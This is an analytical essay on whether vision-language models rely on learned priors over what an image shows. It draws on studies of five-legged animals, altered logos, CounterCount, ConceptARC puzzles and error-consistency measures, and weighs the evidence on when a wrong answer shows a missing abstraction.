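Training a network differently from the start can also reduce its reliance on the scene. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training imitates the way human vision develops. On IllusionBench, they named the scene in 20% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for other models, and were better at finding the shapes. Their internal representations also grouped pictures by shape, whereas CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs mostly grouped them by scene. If these results hold up, the choice and presentation of training pictures can make a network rely more on shape than on scene, which CLIP's 400 million images did not do.

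Learning to generate images may also help. In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on a range of visual tasks, comparing models that can both interpret and generate images with the multimodal models they were based on. The image-generating models generally did worse, but consistently did better on some kinds of task, including visual illusions.

Hemmat and colleagues warned that people could use hidden pictures to get hateful images past automatic filters. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) studies how to detect such images. It also describes two newer test collections. IllusoryVQA hides things like digits and animals in natural scenes, and HC-Bench hides objects and Latin or Chinese text.

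All these tests use shapes that have names, so a model could have learned each one from labelled examples. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using shapes that a program extracted from natural images. Many of these shapes resemble no particular object. Models had to match two pictures of the same shape after its orientation, texture, colour or surroundings had changed. GPT, Gemini and other leading models of the time had trouble with the shapes that had no clear category, seemingly because they relied heavily on recognising what a shape depicted.

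## Animals with extra legs and logos with extra stripes

A model can name a sketched guitar correctly while ignoring the missing colour and wood grain, but if it ignores the fifth leg in a picture of a dog, it will miscount the legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo, Khai-Nguyen Nguyen and colleagues tested five leading multimodal models on pictures like this, and the models nearly always answered four.

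### Adding a leg

Vo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to list 100 well-known animals and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw each one from the side. Gemini then made four separate attempts to add one leg to each picture. The researchers inspected the results by hand, rejected any that were unclear or had the wrong number of legs, and kept one picture per animal. This left 91 animals: 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three.

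The researchers also added a fourth stripe to Adidas logos, a second swoosh to Nike logos and a fifth ring to Audi logos, and put these logos on pictures of shoes and cars. They used code to add or remove a star or stripe on 20 national flags, to remove or replace one piece on a chessboard, and to add or remove a row or column on boards for games such as Go and Sudoku. They also redrew optical illusions so that the well-known answer was wrong, and made grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The test has 1,392 images, counting three sizes of each picture.

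The main questions were "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", with similar wording for the other subjects. Earlier tests had often put a false suggestion in the question, which alone could mislead a model. These questions contained no such suggestion and didn't name the animal.

All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and the best, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. The table lists the average for each subject, and its last column shows the share of all answers that matched the familiar answer, such as four legs for a dog.

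| Subject | Correct | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The illusion questions raise the average because they had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Without them, the models averaged 11.4%.

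The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models recognised the subjects, but not that they could count. A model that had learned that dogs have four legs would also have scored 100% without counting the legs in the picture.

### What a familiar wrong answer can show

Vo and colleagues call the 75.70% figure the bias rate. Since about 83% of the answers were wrong, roughly nine in ten wrong answers gave the familiar number. A model that examined the legs but miscounted them would make more varied mistakes, answering three for some dogs and six for others. Repeating the same wrong answer points to a prior, much like answering 10:10 for every clock. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the familiar number for every altered animal.

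The bias rate doesn't fully separate the two kinds of failure, though, because every altered animal had exactly one extra leg. A model that counted the legs and missed one would also give the familiar number.

Relying on a prior can also be sensible when the view is poor. The odds that a dog has five legs rather than four, after a look at the picture, are

$$\frac{P(5 \mid \text{picture})}{P(4 \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid 5)}{P(\text{picture} \mid 4)} \times \frac{P(5)}{P(4)}.$$

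Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and a blurry picture is 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. The dog is still 100 times more likely to have four legs than five. A perfect reasoner would therefore answer "four" and have a high bias rate on blurry pictures.

People also sometimes give the familiar number when they have little time. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, people gave the right number for 50% of the altered animals and the familiar number for 34%. With 2 seconds, they gave the right number for 94% and the familiar number for 5%. Half the animals each person saw were altered, so people probably became suspicious after the first one, whereas the models had no such warning. Still, the result shows that the extra legs are easy to see with a little more time, so it needs explaining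 why the models answered four even without a time limit.

### Removing the background and giving hints

Vo and colleagues first tested the four-striped Adidas logo on a plain white background, where some models, including o4-mini, could count the stripes. They suspected that a logo's surroundings prompted models to give the familiar answer, so they put the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder.

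Removing the background from the altered pictures raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and more than halved the bias rate. This supports the researchers' suspicion. But the bias rate fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose, so about half of the familiar answers that disappeared became other wrong numbers.

The researchers also gave two models labelled examples of normal and altered animals, along with a hint that the animal they were being asked about had an unusual number of legs. The table divides the answers from both experiments into three groups.

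| | Correct | Familiar answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, all subjects | 17.1% | 75.7% | 7.3% |
| Same, background removed | 38.1% | 35.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1, legs | 9.5% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1, legs, examples and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini, legs | 0.2% | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, legs, examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 78.7% |

With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the familiar number, but it was still right only 8% of the time. Its prior had hidden that it also couldn't count these legs reliably. GPT-4.1 did much better, but the examples had included a five-legged animal, so it could have guessed five for mammals without counting.

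Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", above the picture lowered accuracy for all five models, by 4.49 points on average. This fits the idea that knowledge about the subject causes errors, since the name added no information about the number of stripes or legs.

Models can evidently form expectations from the rest of a picture as well as from training. They couldn't have learned the patterned grids from the web, yet 56% of their wrong counts on these grids matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

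### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On part of the test, their accuracy rose to about 40% as this reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking. But a model may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for it, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

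In a *CDH-Bench* (2026) example that looks like overthinking, a model asked about the fingers on two hands keeps counting six, writing "wait, no" and starting again, and the researchers mark its answer as wrong. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this more directly, with questions about rare but possible scenes. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 51% to 43%.

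Reasoning may help more when a model can also inspect the picture. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could crop and enlarge images, but it used these tools on only 30% of the questions. Its average accuracy on those questions was 52%, compared with 25% overall. Some of this difference may come from which questions it used the tools on. For animals' legs, its accuracy was only 8% even with the tools.

### Where the fifth leg gets lost

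Vo and colleagues tested whether the image encoder's output contained information about the extra leg in a small multimodal model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish the two groups. The classifier was correct on 95.26% of the test pictures. The full model, which receives the same output, was correct on 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

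The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The gap between the two scores is large, but Gemini made the five-legged animals by editing pictures, so the classifier could have learned to recognise traces of editing. Including four-legged animals with some other edit, such as a longer tail, would test this.

The small model also had trouble counting when it had no prior to mislead it. When asked whether simple pictures contained four or five rectangles, it was right only 66% of the time, although a classifier working from the encoder's output was almost perfect. So the language model was poor at using the encoder's information about number.

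### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a later test, addresses several of these problems. It was first released in May 2026 and has since been extended to newer models. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that show the same subject twice, once with its normal number of some part and once with a different number, such as a giraffe with one head and with five. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from spiders to cottages, and most of the counts are small. An image generator made both pictures in each pair, and the researchers checked every pair by hand.

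Sixteen models chose from four numbers, always including the familiar count and the true one. With reasoning switched off, they averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the familiar number for 39.1% of the altered pictures, which is 77% of their errors. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, that share would have been 33%. The results were similar when the models had to write the number themselves.

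People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which can be right even when many individuals are wrong. The researchers also admitted only people who had done well on a trial that included altered pictures, so the participants knew what to expect. The gap between people and models is still far too large for these advantages to explain.

CounterCount also includes pictures with parts removed. A model that says a three-legged cat has four legs has reported a leg that isn't there, which can't be explained by overlooking one. Models gave the familiar number for 64–67% of these pictures, but only 22–36% of those with parts added. This is the best evidence that the familiar answers don't just come from overlooking parts.

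Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook than added ones. Models may also overlook a missing leg because, in ordinary photographs, a leg is often hidden behind another leg or a bush, and the right answer is still four. Training would then reward models for filling in a missing leg, but seldom for ignoring an extra one.

Counting ability also affected the results. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

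### Looking in the right place

When a model builds its answer from a weighted mix of information about patches of the picture, researchers can measure how much weight the counted parts receive. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the altered parts received 35% more weight when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%.

They then increased this weight directly. If the counted parts have a share $a$ of the weight and the researchers multiply it by $\alpha$, the new share is

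$$\frac{\alpha a}{\alpha a + 1 - a}.$$

Tripling the weight of parts that hold 10% of the total raises their share to 25%. Some versions also removed all weight from the rest of the picture. Using the best setting for each of 14 models raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points.

The researchers conclude that the models already had some of the evidence they needed and made too little use of it. The gain supports this only weakly, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings using the same pictures they measured the gain on, which favours settings that did well by luck. The method also depends on a person marking where the counted parts are, which gives the model useful information it didn't have before, although the researchers say they added none.

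Other remedies gave similarly small gains. Blurring everything except the counted parts added 4.3 points, and so did warning the models that some images were altered. Switching on reasoning in four models added 3.8 points. The researchers compare the models' usual answers to fast, automatic thinking in people, which slower thinking can correct. If fast, automatic answering were most of the problem, reasoning should have helped much more.

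Training models to point at objects seems to work better. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by listing the location of each object, was right about 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B reached 90% when it pointed to the legs before answering. But simply telling the five main models to locate each leg and then count raised their accuracy on legs only from 2.1% to 2.8%. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that tagging items one by one in ordinary photographs with few objects clearly helped only one of nine models.

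### Thin legs, odd pictures and unclear questions

Thin legs may well be harder for the models to see, but this probably doesn't fully explain their errors. The models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, and in CounterCount they were right about only 20% of the altered pictures of insects and other crawling creatures, compared with 82% for housing. But tripling the size of the pictures in Vo and colleagues' test raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%, and Molmo's success shows that a model could find the legs in these pictures.

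Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models cropped or enlarged views of the altered part, which improved the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but didn't reliably help the open models. Difficulty seeing the part therefore seems to explain some of the errors, and it would also make a model more likely to rely on its prior.

Flaws in the generated pictures are a less likely cause of the failure. A model might reasonably treat an added leg that looks unnatural as a shadow or a drawing mistake, but people had little trouble with the same animals, and the models also failed on flags and game boards drawn precisely by code. Ma and colleagues used real photographs of unusual scenes where they could find them and generated pictures for the rest, and they also found many familiar wrong answers. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) reports serious weaknesses on real medical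 images of unusual anatomy.

The questions could also be unclear. Someone who asks how many legs "this animal" has might mean the species, and then four is a good answer. To rule this out, Vo and colleagues told the models to answer only from what was visible, which raised average accuracy by just 1.87 points. They also showed each altered animal beside the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, which is very hard to read as a question about the species. The models correctly said no in only 12% of cases.

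The objection is stronger for another of their questions. They asked whether the logos on a pair of shoes were Adidas logos and counted "yes" as wrong if there were four stripes, though many people would call that a misprinted or fake Adidas logo. This affects the yes-or-no results, where the models averaged 25% on altered pictures, but not the counting results.

### Six-fingered hands and newer models

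The failure persists in 2026, although newer models are much better than those of early 2025. GPT-5 scored 30.72% on Vo and colleagues' test but only 4.76% on its questions about animals' legs. By August 2026, *SABRE* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 60.3%, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original study. The newer score may include the yes-or-no questions. Even if these made up a third of the total and the model got every one right, it would have got about 40% of the counting questions right, still well above 16%.

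But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 22.3% on *SABRE*'s own 600 pictures. The researchers designed those to expose weaknesses, so a low score is less surprising, but it shows the model hadn't overcome the problem in general. On CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly on 96.9% of the normal pictures and 47.5% of the altered ones with reasoning off. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B did better on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

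Ma and colleagues measured each model's own priors instead of assuming that all models share the same ones. They asked each question without the picture, left out those the model happened to get right, and asked the rest again with the picture. GPT-5.5 kept its original wrong answer 26% of the time and switched to the right one 70% of the time. Most of the results show that larger models resist their priors better, although Ma and colleagues say they do not. For example, InternVL3.5 kept its original answer 52% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 30% of the time with 38 billion.

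Some leading models still miscount the fingers on six-fingered hands. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a newsletter post from around August 2026, returned to a picture of a hand with an extra finger that GPT, Claude and Gemini had got wrong a year earlier. GPT and Gemini now counted the fingers correctly, but Anthropic's Claude Fable did not. In repeated trials described in the comments on AGI Friday, Fable was wrong all three times and Claude Opus was right all four times. Three times in a row, OpenAI's Sol was wrong at first but right when told to count systematically.

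A reader who tried the same picture of a hand got correct answers from Fable at every effort setting. The person who ran the repeated trials also got wrong answers from both Fable and Opus in one long conversation, where earlier wrong answers may have influenced later ones. These informal trials used a single picture, so they can't show how often any model fails, but they show that one correct answer is poor evidence that a model can count the fingers reliably. Scores on the larger counting tests don't seem to be public yet for the models released in autumn 2026.

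## Whether failure on an unusual shape shows a missing abstraction

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog, or swaps a clock's hands because they are thin, seems never to have grasped what a leg count or a clock reading depends on. Written out, the argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The model answers correctly on ordinary images.
2. The change leaves everything that fixes the answer visible.
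3. A system that had the abstraction would still answer correctly.
4. The model answers wrongly.

Therefore the model lacks the abstraction. This conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. The first two make the third more plausible by ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as that the model can't read any clock or that nobody could see the leg.

### Did the model have the skill to begin with?

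GPT-4.1 meets the first premise because it read ordinary clocks fairly well and did far worse only when the hands or the dial changed. Many other models don't meet it, because they could hardly read ordinary clocks either.

The leg-counting models could get perfect scores on unaltered animals without counting, so their failure on the five-legged dog may not show that the extra leg disrupted a counting skill. A better test would start with drawings of invented creatures with two to nine legs, where knowledge of real animals doesn't help. If a model counted those legs correctly but still said the dog had four, its prior expectation that dogs have four legs would be the likely cause.

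### Visible to whom?

People can easily see the extra leg, but the language model inside a multimodal model receives only the encoder's output. If that output doesn't preserve the extra leg, we can't tell from the language model's wrong answer whether it can count.

Using a classifier, Vo and colleagues found signs of the leg in the output of one small model's encoder, though these may have been traces of editing. The case for a missing abstraction is much stronger when the information survives and the model doesn't use it than when the information is lost before the model can use it. Both failures are equally bad for someone deciding whether to let a model read pressure gauges.

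### Competence and performance

The third premise is the most doubtful, because a system can have an ability and still fail to show it, just as a tired speaker can garble a sentence and still know the grammar. Beger and colleagues use "performance" for observed behaviour, such as a test score, and "competence" for the ability that the test's designers want to measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in the 1960s.

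Firestone applied the distinction to machine vision in 2020. He recommends giving people and networks more similar limits before comparing them, either by restricting the network in the ways human vision is restricted or by restricting people in the ways the network is.

On this view, the third premise should say that a system with the abstraction would still answer correctly unless something else got in the way. That is reasonable, but someone determined to defend a model could use it to excuse any failure. The excuse should count only if someone identifies the obstacle, removes it and finds that the failure goes away.

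Small pictures and unclear instructions explain little of the failure on the animals' legs, since larger pictures and clearer instructions helped only a little. The Claude models improved much more on the clock hands, which they almost stopped swapping once synthsentience coloured the hands and explained the colours. But the colours gave the models a reliable way to tell the hands apart, which they had lacked, so the improvement doesn't show that they could already distinguish the plain hands.

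### Upside-down faces

People also fail to recognise pictures when every feature is in view. For example, a face is much harder to recognise upside down. Robert Yin found in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces* (1969) that inversion hurt people's memory for faces more than their memory for other things they usually see upright, such as houses.

Turning a face upside down can also hide an obvious change to it. In 1980 the psychologist Peter Thompson took a portrait of Margaret Thatcher and turned only the eyes and mouth upside down. The result looks grotesque when the portrait is upright, but most people hardly notice anything odd when the whole portrait is upside down. So people are not fully invariant to turning a face, and they also become less sensitive to its features when it is turned.

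If the third premise held without exception, people would lack the abstraction of a face. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the trouble lies in treating an abstraction as something a system either has or doesn't have. The condition for invariance can instead name a range of appearances $A$:

$$M(s,a) = M(s,a') \quad \text{for all } a, a' \text{ in } A.$$

People can recognise a familiar face across a range of lighting, hairstyles and expressions, but that range extends much less to upside-down views. GPT-4.1's range for clocks included the usual hands but only partly extended to thin ones. A failure on an image shows that the range doesn't fully include that image, but it can't show that the range is empty. Most people use "memorised" to mean that the range is hardly wider than the training pictures.

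People sometimes fail to recognize an object because they lack time, not ability. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, people misnamed many oddly posed objects after a 40-millisecond glimpse but hardly any with no time limit. A model's closest equivalents to more time are longer reasoning, tools for enlarging the picture and repeated attempts. A failure that persists through all of these is stronger evidence of a missing abstraction than one wrong answer given quickly.

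### Errors that repeat

The best reply to the competence defence is that slips should vary from one attempt to the next, whereas a wrong rule should keep producing the same wrong answer. Suppose a model counts legs but randomly misses the fifth leg half the time. It would answer "four" for ten five-legged dogs in a row with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in 1,000. A model that answers "four" without examining the legs would do so every time. Ten such answers therefore favour the wrong rule over random slips by about 1,000 to 1.

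But a model whose encoder blurs away every added leg would also answer "four" ten times, so repetition rules out random errors but not a constant failure to see the added leg. To distinguish that failure from a rule of giving the usual number, researchers need pictures for which the two predict different answers. CounterCount provides these by removing parts. The models' familiar answers to these pictures are hard to blame on overlooked parts, because the familiar number is higher than the number shown.

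*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual questions that people find easy, includes an example of each pattern. One picture contains a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto". Four leading models each read it three times, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout", which such a bubble would normally contain. Another picture has 106 rings of the same colour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121. In the first case, a prior seems to have overridden the letters, while in the second the model seems to have the concept of counting but can't apply it to so many rings. Su and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how common either pattern is.

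### The dispute over models of human vision

Patterned failures also became central to an argument among vision scientists. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) rejected the view, held by many, that deep networks are the best available models of human object recognition. That view rested on evidence that networks classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain activity better than rival models do. Bowers and colleagues object that the usual comparisons don't test which features produce the good predictions. If texture and shape go together in the test photographs, for instance, a network that uses texture can predict the answers of people who use shape. They argue that networks reproduce almost none of the known human results from experiments in which psychologists vary one feature at a time.

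The article appeared with many published replies. Golan, Taylor and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating many hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so a failure is evidence against the network tested, not the whole approach. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, in *Neither Hype nor Gloom Do DNNs Justice*, added that networks change quickly and often overcome the limitations critics describe.

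The visual anagrams support both replies on one point, since SigLIP used the arrangement of parts, which AlexNet and VGG-19 had seemed to ignore. But Golan and colleagues' reply that a failure concerns only the network tested also applies to successes. By that reasoning, one model's good score is no reason to assume that another has the same ability.

Bowers and colleagues were also asking a different question, whether networks are good models of human vision. A network that recognised bears by some reliable feature that people never use would be a poor model. It could still meet both conditions for abstraction, since these don't depend on how a system reaches its answer.

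### Right answers from unintended rules

Success on an unusual picture does not necessarily show that a model has an abstraction, either. The model may have been trained on similar pictures, which partly explains why CLIP recognised sketches. It may also have used a rule that the test's designers never thought of.

Beger and colleagues looked for such rules in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave the puzzles to three models, once as images and once as text with a number for each colour. The models had to state their rule as well as produce the new grid, and they could write and run Python code. People had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study.

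The researchers classified every rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that fits the examples, or a wrong one. The table's second column gives the share of correct answers whose stated rule was unintended or wrong. The figures for models are for text input, and those for people are for images.

| | Correct, text | Of these, other rule | Correct, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
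| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 7% | 73% | not collected for wrong answers |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. In one puzzle, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, even though the numbers were arbitrary labels, but it produced the wrong grid on the test.

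The contrast between o3's 27% and people's 7% is less certain than it looks. People saw colours, so they had no numbers to sort, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from text. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be considerably smaller than 20 percentage points.

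With images, by contrast, the score makes the models look worse than they are. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%, so it got the grid wrong on at least three quarters of the puzzles whose rule it had found. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for example. Concluding from a wrong answer that a model lacked the abstraction would often have been a mistake here.

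How much credit a model deserves for stating a rule is debatable. Beger and colleagues found that a model's output grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules do relate to the answers. But the Claude models that read 7:45 as 8:45 could also explain correctly how an hour hand works. Under the definition of abstraction used here, a model has to read the clock correctly, and reciting the rule doesn't count. Even if stating the rule did count, o3 found the intended one for only 40% of the image puzzles, so its difficulty went beyond producing the grid.

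The models' rules also varied between runs of the same puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 text puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare.

A larger follow-up tests whether models can apply a rule repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They gave the puzzles as text to eight open reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual test grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

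Simple arithmetic weakens this as evidence against any real grasp of the rules. If a model had a 63.5% chance of getting each grid right on every puzzle, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten grids right on only about 1% of puzzles ($0.635^{10}$). If the best result was near 24%, the model must have applied some rules very reliably and others hardly at all.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. The models represented puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, in similar ways, even when the puzzles' rules and scenes differed. The similarity was much weaker among puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside". The models had apparently formed general categories, but not mainly the ones the test was designed around. A model that fails to use the intended abstraction may therefore have a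 different one.

### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Two systems can have the same score and reach it in very different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing which images each one gets wrong, using the error consistency that Ollikka and colleagues later applied to rotated objects. If two observers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

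$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

As before, $\kappa$ is the amount by which their actual match exceeds this share, divided by one minus the share.

In Geirhos and colleagues' data, people identified 75% of black silhouettes correctly and convolutional networks 54%. The overlap expected by chance is $0.75 \times 0.54 + 0.25 \times 0.46$, or 52%. If a person and a network matched on 60% of the silhouettes, $\kappa$ would be 0.08 divided by 0.48, about 0.17. The highest possible $\kappa$ here is 0.56, because a 21-point gap in accuracy means that the two must differ on at least 21% of the images.

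The researchers tested 16 standard convolutional networks. On the cue-conflict pictures, consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better at 0.066, and AlexNet, the oldest of the group, reached 0.080. Yet CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a consistency of 0.711 with each other. Silhouettes were a partial exception, as the more accurate networks made more human-like errors on them.

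A consistency of zero doesn't always imply different strategies, although Geirhos and colleagues say it does. Two people who add numbers in the same way but make random typing errors would have a consistency near zero. Random slips can't explain these results, though, because people tended to fail on the same pictures as other people, and networks on the same pictures as other networks. The networks of that period almost certainly used different information from people.

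The measure is little help with five-legged dogs, because it needs errors from both models and people, and people make very few. It also measures how much models resemble people, which is a separate matter from abstraction, as in the dispute over Bowers and colleagues' article.

### Asking the same thing again

Testing a model on several versions of a question works even when people make no errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no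 steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to get all four versions right on repeated attempts, and the same five passed 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. All five reached 100% on a lenient score that required only one success in four tries, so none of them failed a family on all four tries.

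Passing a family apparently takes 16 correct answers, four for each version. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would pass about 61% of the families ($0.97^{16}$). At 98% accuracy it would pass about 72%. All five models passed more than 80%, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in particular families. The models were unreliable on a limited set of questions, rather than generally prone to slips or completely unable to answer certain questions.

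Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as failures of visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so the models must have been at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had an image. Longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

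The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong in four attempts, and they favoured failures that would look absurd to the public. The scores therefore can't show how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use.

HumanSightBench is much harder for models, although its questions are also easy for people. Su and colleagues included each of its 2,876 questions only after three people had answered it correctly. They removed questions that a model could answer without the image, and then those that current models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models both overall, with 65.6%, and on counting, with only 27.5%.

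These scores are generous to the models because a question counted as correct if a model answered it correctly at least once in three tries. A model could score 65.6% by always answering about two thirds of the questions correctly and never the rest, or by having a 30% chance on every question, since the chance of at least one success in three tries is then $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%. The first model would have definite gaps in what it can do, but the second would only be unreliable. The low counting score is better evidence of a gap, because a model that could usually count these objects would have succeeded at least once on most of the questions. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed all three times on 61.8% of the counting questions.

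Su and colleagues don't report what share of errors comes from perception. They say their checks reduce other causes of error, such as unclear questions, but can't show that perception caused a particular wrong answer. The 73% in Humanity's First Exam calls for the same caution, because it describes the kind of mistake more than its cause. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs makes the same kind of mistake whether its encoder lost the fifth leg, its language model ignored it, or the model didn't count at all.
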